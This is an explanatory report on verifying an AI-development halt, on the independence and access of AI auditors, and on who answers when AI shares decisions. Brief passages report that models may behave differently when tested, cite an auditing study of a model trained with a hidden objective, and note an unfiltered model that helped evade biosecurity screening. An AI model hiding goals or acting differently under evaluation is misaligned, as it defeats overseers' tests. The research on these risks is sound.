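Syria is the most worrying case, because inspectors found the breach and the punishment was still weak. NIPP (2026), a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, complains that the US government is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. A government that expects such reluctance from its rivals has less reason to comply. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, inspection works only if detected violations reliably lead to a penalty.

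Under MIRI's draft, a country would have to admit a challenge inspection within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, but only after the Executive Council had agreed by consensus. This is a serious weakness, because the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council vote to stop it, although no member asked for a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. A veto under MIRI's draft would look suspicious and might lead the other side to leave the treaty, but the suspected project could continue in the meantime.

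### Objections and replies

Neither Washington nor Beijing has agreed to anything like this. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The two governments have a channel for discussing AI safety, though Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* noted that Beijing had announced the dialogue as a result of the May 2026 summit while Washington had issued no parallel statement. Chinese and Western researchers have also begun working together on the technical questions. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares verification by human oversight, by technical proof and through the computing infrastructure, and finds that the methods vary in maturity. Panda thinks politics has been the main obstacle to nuclear verification and will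 probably be the main one for AI too.

Governments also fear that inspectors will spy. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. Daley recounts that they failed to agree on a complete ban, and that the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which would have needed inspections. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that arms control is rare mainly because a state has to reveal enough to prove its compliance without revealing so much that it endangers its own security.

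The Oxford scheme directly addresses this problem, because B would receive a result but none of A's data. It probably can't remove the problem completely. Daley points out that better AI tools would help inspectors detect cheating but also infer secrets from the same evidence. A record of power use that proves A kept below a limit might also reveal how efficient A's methods were. The scheme would weaken China's objection to giving outsiders access to training and weights, but Chinese officials would still have to trust the hardware.

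Falling computing needs may be a greater threat than hidden data centres. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the draft would leave unmonitored, would take about two years to perform the banned 10²⁴ operations. But each year researchers have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three. After three years at that rate, matching a model that once took 10²⁴ operations would take one twenty-seventh as many, which the same 16 chips could perform in about 27 days.

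The draft would address this by restricting research into more efficient training and better AI chips. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could keep track of the most important researchers, since the top AI companies employ only about 5,000, of whom a few hundred may be critical. That may be feasible, but officials would interview scientists and decide which ideas they could publish. Scher and colleagues say they dislike this part of the plan. But it is hard to see how a long halt could work without it, though a short pause would need less of it.

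States that stay out would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them, and might face sanctions. If a country still tried to build a superintelligence, members could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the project. This presumably includes sabotage or military force, which would be extremely dangerous against a state with nuclear weapons. The reliance on such threats is the weakest part of the case for a complete halt. A treaty about warnings or safety tests would need them less, because a country could join without giving up its most ambitious projects.

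Smaller countries might worry more about the treaty's leaders than about the states outside it. The draft would allow devices that let the Executive Council switch off chips remotely, so Kenya's data centres could come to depend on the goodwill of the US and Chinese governments. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That is a good reason to want some public control, but it doesn't explain why two governments should have all of it. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any use of verification equipment for enforcement. Seats for other states on the Council would also help, although each new member with a veto would slow its decisions.

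A halt would also delay any benefits of more capable AI. The draft would allow existing models and exempt safe uses such as medical technology, so the hospital could keep its alarm and probably buy better ones. But the hospital would go without any treatment that only a much more capable general model could discover.

A 10% chance of killing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 800 million lives. A 20-year halt that removed this risk entirely would save lives overall unless advanced AI would have prevented more than 40 million deaths a year, which is two-thirds of the roughly 60 million deaths a year from all causes. But if the halt reduced the risk only from 10% to 9%, the threshold would fall to 4 million deaths a year, and advanced AI might well prevent more than that. Someone who accepts the 10% estimate could therefore still oppose a halt if they doubted that states would enforce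 it well enough to make much difference.

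## Whether outside checkers can be independent and see enough

Auditors, certifiers and treaty inspectors can fail in two ways. They may find a problem but play it down because they depend on the organisation they are checking. Or they may be honest but miss a problem because they saw too little or had no good test for it. Fixing one failure doesn't fix the other, since even an independent auditor can't assess documents it never received.

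The six developers that signed the White House accord have until 31 December 2026 to hire an auditor. The accord has no rules to ensure that auditors are independent or can see enough.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on independence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required highly polluting plants to have a yearly audit by an outside firm. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

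Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, under rules that otherwise looked strict. Auditors had to hold relevant degrees and renew their certification every two years. They could lose it for a false report, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480), but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

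The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
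- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the study, the researchers sent the colleges to a sample of plants under the old system to compare reported pollution with actual pollution in both groups. The audit reports under the old system turned out to be largely false. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges' repeat measurements showed that 59% exceeded it.

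An auditor who makes up a reading has good reason to put it just below the limit, so that the plant passes without looking suspiciously clean. The next table shows the share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| | In the auditors' reports | In the repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely passed about 29% of readings. The new system cut that by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

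Average pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or by 0.11 to 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator saving its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants. Honest audits reduced pollution in Gujarat partly because plants already faced serious penalties if they were reported for high pollution.

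Some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at those under the new one. So the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. This suggests that a developer cannot ensure an audit is independent just by hiring a reputable firm.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. But reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software that leaves neither auditors nor officials any choice. The new guidelines also require double-checks of the auditors' work, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*.

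### A market with a handful of clients

Frontier developers choose and pay their own auditors today, and would still do so under the FRONTIER Act. The central fund would be the easiest part of the Gujarat system to copy. At the $1 million that Brundage and colleagues estimate for a moderately deep audit, six developers would pay $6 million a year into it in total. But the auditor might then try to please whoever ran the fund. If a government ran it and wanted its own country's developers to win, the auditor would have a new reason to be lenient.

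Random assignment would probably improve AI audits less than it improved pollution audits. An audit team in Gujarat could take up to 15 plants, so each plant made up about 7% of a full workload. An AI auditor with three equal clients would lose a third of its income if one left. Random assignment stops a developer from dismissing its auditor this year, but the auditor may still hope to sell the developer other services, and the auditor's staff may hope to work there. The regulator would need rules against both. It would also need enough qualified firms to choose from, since a random draw between two firms gives little protection.

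It would be better to repeat part of every audit than to repeat 20% of audits in full. With six audits a year, 20% is about one, so most developers' audits would go unchecked. Suppose instead that a second team repeats 20 of the 100 tests in each audit, chosen at random. If an auditor falsified 10 of the 100 results, the second team would have about a 90% chance of repeating at least one of the falsified tests.

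An AI audit is easier to recheck than a pollution audit in one respect, because the developer can store the exact version of the model that the auditor tested. In Gujarat, a repeat visit typically came ten days after the audit, by which time the plant's emissions could have changed. But AI evaluators still lack agreed tests for most dangers, while pollution inspectors agree on how to measure particles in a chimney. Without agreed tests, it would be risky to pay AI auditors for accuracy as judged by a second team's recheck, because the second team could be the one that was wrong.

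### What Congress changed after Enron

Reforms of financial auditing have been more cautious than Gujarat's. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt, and Enron collapsed in 2001.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created a non-profit body that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. The act also restricted the other services auditors can sell to the companies they audit. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, wanted to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. The audited company still chooses and pays the auditor. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally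 changed the incentive this gives auditors.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act would have barred much of the non-audit work for which Enron paid Andersen $27 million, but Enron would still have paid Andersen the $25 million audit fee. A supervisor who inspects AI auditors, as Brundage and colleagues propose, would also be a partial improvement, because a false report would become riskier for the auditor but no less profitable.

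### When the audited company decides whether the law applies

An independent auditor is of no use if the company can decide it doesn't need one. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers automated tools that help employers decide whom to hire or promote. Employers who use them must get an independent audit for race and sex bias every year, publish the results, and tell applicants about the tool.

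For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers. The students found published audits from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. This doesn't prove that the others broke the law. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether their software plays a large enough part in a decision for the law to cover it. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer had no such tool, had decided that the law did not apply, or was ignoring it.

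The published audits also reported suspiciously good results. The audits compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 40% of women and 50% of men, the ratio is 0.8, a common warning threshold in American discrimination cases. Nearly all the published ratios were above that. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law did not cover them and so published no audit.

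City officials did little to find out whether companies were complying. The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) reports that the responsible city department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

A law on AI audits therefore needs a trigger that a company can't avoid by reinterpreting it, and an official who asks about missing reports. Thresholds for computing power and revenue, such as those in the FRONTIER Act, are better than New York's test in this respect, because a company can't easily dispute how much it earned.

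### How much evaluators can see

A taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has tried to standardise the access that developers give to outside evaluators. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including some from frontier developers. Google supported the project. The paper's three levels of access describe what an evaluator can see, whereas the AALs discussed earlier measure how much confidence an audit gives.

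| Access | What the evaluator can use | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers to questions, and basic documents | Basic checks and a search for weaknesses |
| Grey-box | Some internal data, such as how likely the model considered each word; the ability to retrain the model on new examples; fuller documents | A better estimate of the most the model can do |
| White-box | The weights, training data, design records and the developer's own test findings | Probably the most accurate assessment of risk |

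Developers differ widely in how much access they give outside evaluators. Those that signed the EU's Code of Practice have promised evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including access to model versions without safeguards where appropriate. But the Code doesn't define "sufficient", so a developer can offer only black-box access and claim that it meets the requirement.

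Developers have reason to be cautious about giving evaluators access. Hurel and colleagues list seven security risks, including theft of the model, a stolen password and an evaluator's account that stays open after the work ends. They rate the severity of each risk for each type of access, match the risks with technical, procedural or contractual safeguards, and make the developer, the evaluator or both responsible for each safeguard. Two of their principles are that evaluators should get only the access they need and only for a limited time.

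For example, an evaluator testing a model without its filters doesn't need to see the training data, and the developer could close the evaluator's account after two weeks.

The scheme weakens the argument that deep access is too dangerous, but it doesn't oblige a developer to grant any. Hurel and colleagues deliberately leave "sufficient access" undefined, so a regulator or a large customer would have to set the minimum.

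Some evaluators already get quite deep access. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, tested an OpenAI model before the model's release on 17 November and described the results in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). OpenAI provided several versions, including one with no biological safeguards. SecureBio received access on 26 October, delivered its first findings four days later and finished its report on 13 November.

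OpenAI trains such a model to refuse dangerous requests and adds separate filters. With the filters off, an early version rarely refused requests that tested whether it would help someone evade biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of these requests. The versions with full safeguards had refused them throughout, so the weakness would have mattered only if the filters had failed.

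SecureBio's work shows what an outside evaluator can achieve in under three weeks. However, passing the same test after a fix is weaker evidence than passing it the first time, because a developer can correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying weakness. SecureBio would need new questions to check whether the weakness itself was fixed. It also depended on OpenAI for the versions it tested and the time it had to test them.

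### Access to people

Auditors may need conversations with staff more than they need documents and models. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, says an auditor with a million documents can get as little done as one with none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*. An employee can tell an auditor which of the million documents to read. Chiodo also thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because nobody else can check that role's work.

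In September 2026, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators in frontier AI companies. At Anthropic, they would get access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. The company could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable.

Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called this arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo explains that auditors with a desk and a badge go to staff drinks, make friends and then find it harder to criticise them. This is difficult to solve because the same closeness helps auditors learn more. Gujarat's auditors spent about a day at a plant on each of three visits a year, whereas an evaluator inside a developer might stay for months. Replacing evaluators regularly would help, but it would remove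 people who had just learned how the company works.

Edwards and Chiodo also distrust the right to redact. Edwards expects the company to choose what to remove for political and commercial reasons. This problem seems easier to fix, because a third party bound to secrecy could read the full and redacted reports and state publicly whether the company had removed anything important.

Access to staff also depends on whether they feel free to talk. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking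 out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR, the non-profit evaluator, was the job, and that the company objected to the way this was done.

Outsiders can't judge who is right, since most of the evidence is inside OpenAI. A developer needs rules about confidential information, and accidental exposure is one of the seven risks on the RUSI list. But the effect on other employees doesn't depend on who is right. They know that three colleagues lost their jobs and that at least one of them links this to contact with an evaluator. The three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

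An audit contract could reduce this danger by stating in advance what employees may discuss with the auditor. The auditor, rather than a manager, should choose whom to interview. Before disciplining someone over such a conversation, a developer could be required to show an arbitrator which rule the person had broken.

### How well tests predict behaviour

An evaluator with full access still has to use a limited number of tests to predict how a model will behave in millions of conversations. Suppose a model passes all 1,000 tests of a safeguard. A model that failed 0.3% of the time would have about a 95% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 tries, so the evaluator can be fairly confident that the true failure rate is below 0.3%. At 10 million uses a day, the model could still fail up to 30,000 times a day. The number could be higher if the tests don't closely resemble real use.

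Models may also act differently when someone is testing them, so Chiodo proposes that auditors sample what a model does in ordinary use. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the non-profit AI lab Transluce, objects that such sampling can't reveal new problems before they happen. Auditors probably need both methods, using tests to look for dangers that have not yet appeared and samples to check whether the tests were realistic.

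Tests are most informative when a model succeeds at something dangerous. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes attacks on a simulated company network where the testers had not deliberately left a way in. Both models succeeded with their cyber safeguards switched off. This proves they can carry out such an attack without those safeguards, but it doesn't show how often the public versions would help an attacker. If the models had failed, the institute would have learned less, because better tools or a few more attempts might have changed the result.

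It is harder to test what a model is inclined to do. Chicago Policy Review's *AI mishaps are warning signs we can't ignore* reports that one outside organisation doubted how much evidence it could gain about the alignment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, meaning whether the model reliably acts as its developer intends. The evaluator deserves credit for admitting this doubt, which could not have been recorded on a pass-or-fail certificate.

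The AI Security Institute (2026), the British government's testing body, reached a similar conclusion about the whole field in a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November 2026, which his office published the next day. In passages quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute says that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. It is "highly uncertain" but believes that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) also quotes a warning that monitoring could weaken just as AI systems take over more of AI development.

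If the institute is right, no auditor can honestly confirm that a developer has made a very capable model safe. An auditor could report at most that the developer used the best available methods and that these may not be good enough. An IVO under the FRONTIER Act would still have to decide whether the safeguards were "adequate", and would be under pressure to give a more reassuring answer.

The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* warns that automated research could outpace the ability to measure capabilities and assess risks, which would make audit reports go out of date even sooner.

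The institute is more independent than a commercial auditor because the British government pays for it. But in November Burnham was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help with evaluations, according to the Prime Minister's Office. An evaluator that works by invitation has to consider whether the developer will invite it back. The British government also wants the economic benefits of AI, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

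### Repeat audits and planted faults

Researchers could measure both of these problems, but they could not simply repeat the Gujarat experiment, because there are only six developers. Suppose they randomly put three under a new payment system and left three under the old one. Even if every developer under the new system got stricter audits than every developer under the old one, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20.

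Repeat audits would provide more data. A team chosen by the developer and a team paid from a central fund could examine the same stored version of a model, with the same access and without seeing each other's results. Honest disagreements should go in both directions. If the teams disagreed on ten separate points, the developer's chosen team would have about a 1% chance of being more lenient on at least nine of them by luck alone. An even split would suggest that payment matters less than critics fear, though both teams might still be lenient because they hope for jobs at the developer.

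Planting faults in a model could show how much its auditors miss. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only question the model, failed. Four teams and one fault are too few to give a reliable rate, but the result supports the argument for giving auditors deeper access.

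A regulator could routinely test auditors by asking a trusted third party to hide 20 faults in a copy of a developer's models and records, such as an altered test log or a safeguard that fails in one language. If an auditor found 12, it would have missed 40% of the planted faults. A low score would be more informative than a high one, because real faults may be harder to find than planted ones.

Two teams can also estimate how many real faults they have both missed. Suppose one team finds 20, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's faults, so it probably found about half of all the faults, which suggests a total of 30. Together the teams found 25, so they missed about five. This assumes that the teams search independently. If both use the same standard tests, they will tend to miss the same faults and the true number missed will be higher,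 which is a good reason to hire teams with different methods.

None of these exercises can test for a danger that nobody has imagined. To address this, auditors could forecast before a release the number of serious incidents in the following year, and a regulator could compare the forecast with the incident reports. An auditor who predicted 10 and saw 100 would have to explain what the tests had missed.

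## Who answers when people and AI systems share a decision

An auditor might establish that a hospital's AI alarm misses one emergency in 50, but somebody would still have to decide who answers for the death of a patient whose emergency it missed. The nurse relied on the alarm, the hospital chose it and the developer trained it. Each had some control over what happened, but perhaps none had enough to be fairly blamed.

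### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias concluded that nobody could fairly be held responsible for some of the harm done by machines that learn from experience. People normally blame someone for an outcome only if that person understood the situation and could have acted differently, and these machines make both conditions harder to meet. Matthias says that whoever makes or runs such a machine is "in principle not capable of predicting" what it will do (quoted in Mukherjee and Chang, *Operational Agency*, 2026). He also thought it unrealistic to give them up.

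Mukherjee and Chang show how the gap could arise in court. In their example, a user asks an AI agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates several more agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user can say that the request was lawful and that nobody could supervise every step. The developer can say that it sells a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses. Nobody can sue the agents, because they have no legal standing.

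The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish raises the opposite worry in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), arguing that when a largely automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human, who may have had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, but they charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Vasquez had been looking at a phone, so she deserved some of the blame. Federal investigators also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the boredom of watching a machine that is usually right.

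Matthias and Elish may both be right. If nobody clearly deserves the blame, an organisation under pressure to name someone can easily pick whoever last operated the controls.

Other philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Deborah Johnson argues in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that people decide how to assign duties around a machine, and could refuse to accept a machine that nobody answers for. Daniel Tigard points out in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that holding someone responsible can take several forms. A hospital that doesn't deserve moral blame for a death can still owe the family an explanation and a change in its practice. Arguably, a developer that knowingly releases an unpredictable model is also responsible for the harm it does, just as a tiger's owner is responsible for a bite without knowing in advance whom the tiger will bite.

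These replies work well for accountability in Bovens's sense, since a court or regulator can demand an explanation and compensation without showing that anyone was wicked. They are less convincing for punishment, because it would be hard to justify imprisoning an engineer for an error nobody could have foreseen, even if the company took a risk by selling the product.

### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

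Many rules try to close the accountability gap by having a person review what the AI produces. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that writers on language models often call for human review without specifying who should do it, on what evidence, or with what authority to overrule. They also found that researchers had argued for most accountability mechanisms without measuring them.

Recent experiments suggest that people reviewing AI output miss many of its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, but for half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six.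 Those doctors averaged 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the doctors who saw no planted errors. The trial was small, but half of the advice those doctors saw was wrong, which should have made the errors easier to suspect than in a product that usually works.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in hiring. In the study, 528 people chose between job applicants with comparable CVs. Without AI advice, or with unbiased advice, they chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When a simulated AI favoured one race, they favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. Some participants were swayed even though they thought the advice was poor.

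In *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues had people judge fictional criminal defendants with help from a supposed AI. Wrong advice harmed people's judgements more when they saw it before judging the case themselves.

A reviewer also needs to be good at the task. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined results from 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to improve results where people were better than the AI, and to worsen them where the AI was better.

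A human reviewer can add more errors than they remove. Suppose an AI gets 40 of every 1,000 cases wrong, and a reviewer catches 60% of those errors but wrongly overrules 2% of the correct answers. The reviewer misses 16 errors and adds about 19, so the total falls only from 40 to about 35. If a better model gets just 10 wrong, the same reviewer misses 4 and adds about 20, so the total rises from 10 to about 24.

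A hospital shouldn't assume, then, that a reviewer makes an AI safer. It could test this with a method from airport security, where software inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans and records whether screeners notice. By planting errors in the AI's output, the hospital could estimate how many real errors a nurse or doctor would catch with the time and information they are given.

Reviewers may also have a legal reason to agree with the machine. Brown University researchers asked 652 adults to consider a malpractice case in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) gives the results.

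| What the mock jurors heard | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% |
| An AI had flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| An AI had flagged it, but half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% |

In a second study, published in March 2026, about 75% of participants sided against a radiologist who had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it. This fell to 53% when the radiologist had also read the scan before the AI flagged it. Reading the scan first therefore seems to protect radiologists in court as well as improve their judgement, but it takes more time, which removes part of the reason for buying the AI.

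### Utah's acne prescriptions

A one-year pilot in Utah shows how responsibility shifts as review becomes less strict. In October 2026, Nolla Health began offering adults there a first prescription for an acne cream without a doctor's visit. Prices start at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the AI uses photographs of the face and structured medical data, and can choose only from a list of preapproved treatments. It does not handle severe acne or prescribe pills.

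| Patients | What the physician does | Who can stop a wrong prescription | Who would probably answer for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it | The physician and the company | The physician and the company |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions daily, after the fact | The company, or a pharmacist who happens to notice | Mainly the company; the physician for overlooking an error in the review |
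| After the 500th | Checks a sample every week | The company, or a pharmacist who happens to notice | The company; the physician only for cases in the sample |

Suppose the AI mistakes rosacea for acne and chooses a cream that makes it worse. If this happens to one of the first 100 patients, the physician can look at the photograph and reject the cream. It is fair to hold the physician partly responsible, because they have real power to refuse. There is still some risk that the physician becomes a crumple zone, taking the blame for the system's failures. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations, so a tired physician who approved everything would seem to be right about 96 times in 100.

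After the 100th patient, the cream may already be on a patient's face when the physician opens the file. A quick message could limit the damage, but only the company could have prevented it, by designing the system better or telling it to refer uncertain cases to a doctor. After the 500th patient, the physician never sees most of the mistakes.

The early stages reveal little about rare faults. A fault that affects one patient in 200 has about a 39% chance of appearing at least once among the first 100 patients, and about a 92% chance among the first 500. Suppose the app then treats 500 new patients a week and the physician checks 25 of them. The physician would take more than eight weeks on average to come across a faulty prescription, and by then about 20 patients would have received one.

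The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the state's contract with Nolla, sensibly makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the service. Nolla's terms of use may not disclaim or limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. Patients who suffer physical harm, such as worsened rosacea, can still sue the company under any law the state hasn't waived.

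The state accepts much less responsibility. The contract states that it is not an endorsement, and FindLaw's *Regulatory mitigation agreements* reproduces a 2025 Utah statute under which the state is not liable for claims arising from such pilots. Officials who decide how quickly to loosen review therefore won't be liable if they get it wrong, though other officials can object. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the head of the agency that regulates the industry must approve each pilot along with the office.

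Doctors have objected too. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in a letter that it had learned late of an earlier agreement letting a company called Doctronic use AI to renew existing prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) notes that 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter. They wanted the state to suspend the pilot, arguing that a renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment. The pilot continued, but a practitioner was still authorising every request in November, according to Tanner's *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (2026).

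Federal law could still disrupt these arrangements. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, points out that a state can waive only its own rules. It is unclear whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs federal review, or whether federal law allows an AI to prescribe at all.

On 24 November Utah's AI office published a draft law that would settle some of the state questions. Nonalgorithmic reports that it defines "meaningful review" as a licensed provider evaluating the specific output for the specific patient beforehand, with authority to change or reject it. Checking a sample or checking afterwards doesn't count, nor does review by someone with too many cases, too little time or too little information. Under this definition, Nolla's pilot has meaningful review only for its first 100 patients.

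For systems that act before a clinician reviews them, the draft would treat whoever controls the system as a health care provider, whom patients could sue for malpractice. Those in control include the developer and anyone with the practical ability to configure or disable the system, and a patient could recover full damages from any of them. This answers Matthias well because it ties responsibility to the power to switch the system off, which someone always has even if nobody can predict what the system will do. The rule might also cover a hospital that had only adjusted a few settings.

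The draft is less satisfactory for systems that only advise. If a clinician acts on a wrong output, a court would presume that the clinician met the standard of care unless the error was reasonably detectable. A clinician who overrules a correct output gets no such presumption, and the Brown experiments suggest that jurors would judge that clinician harshly. Clinicians therefore have a reason to defer to the AI, which is the habit that review is supposed to correct. The presumption would not protect the hospital or the developer, so the family in the hospital case could still sue them. It is less clear whether the presumption would protect the nurse, since the alarm stayed silent and there was no output to act on.

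### Agents that buy and sign contracts

Nolla's AI chooses from a short list, whereas a general-purpose agent may book flights, send emails and agree to contracts. The best-known case on who answers for an AI system's promises involved a much simpler chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot said that Moffatt could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline refused to pay because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

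Air Canada argued, in effect, that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this, found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to fault, because the airline chose the chatbot, put it on its own website and could correct it.

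Customers are in a weaker position when the agent works for them. Suppose a shopping agent books a non-refundable $3,000 flight to the wrong city. The airline did nothing wrong and will want to keep the money. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every American state has adopted, allows software agents to form a contract even if no person reviewed it. The act lets people undo some mistakes they make while dealing with another party's software, but it doesn't clearly cover mistakes made by their own software.

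The customer could turn to the company that supplied the agent, but the company's terms may leave the customer with most of the loss. OpenAI's 2025 terms for American consumers capped its liability at $100 or what the customer had paid for the service over the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. Someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $240 of the $3,000, unless a court set the cap aside. A government can forbid such terms, as Utah did in its contract with Nolla, although that ban doesn't mention purely financial loss.

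In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI propose that at least one person or organisation should be accountable for each uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) suggests finding that party through agent identifiers and activity logs. An identifier would tell others they are dealing with an AI and could link to information about who is behind it. The logs would record what the agent did.

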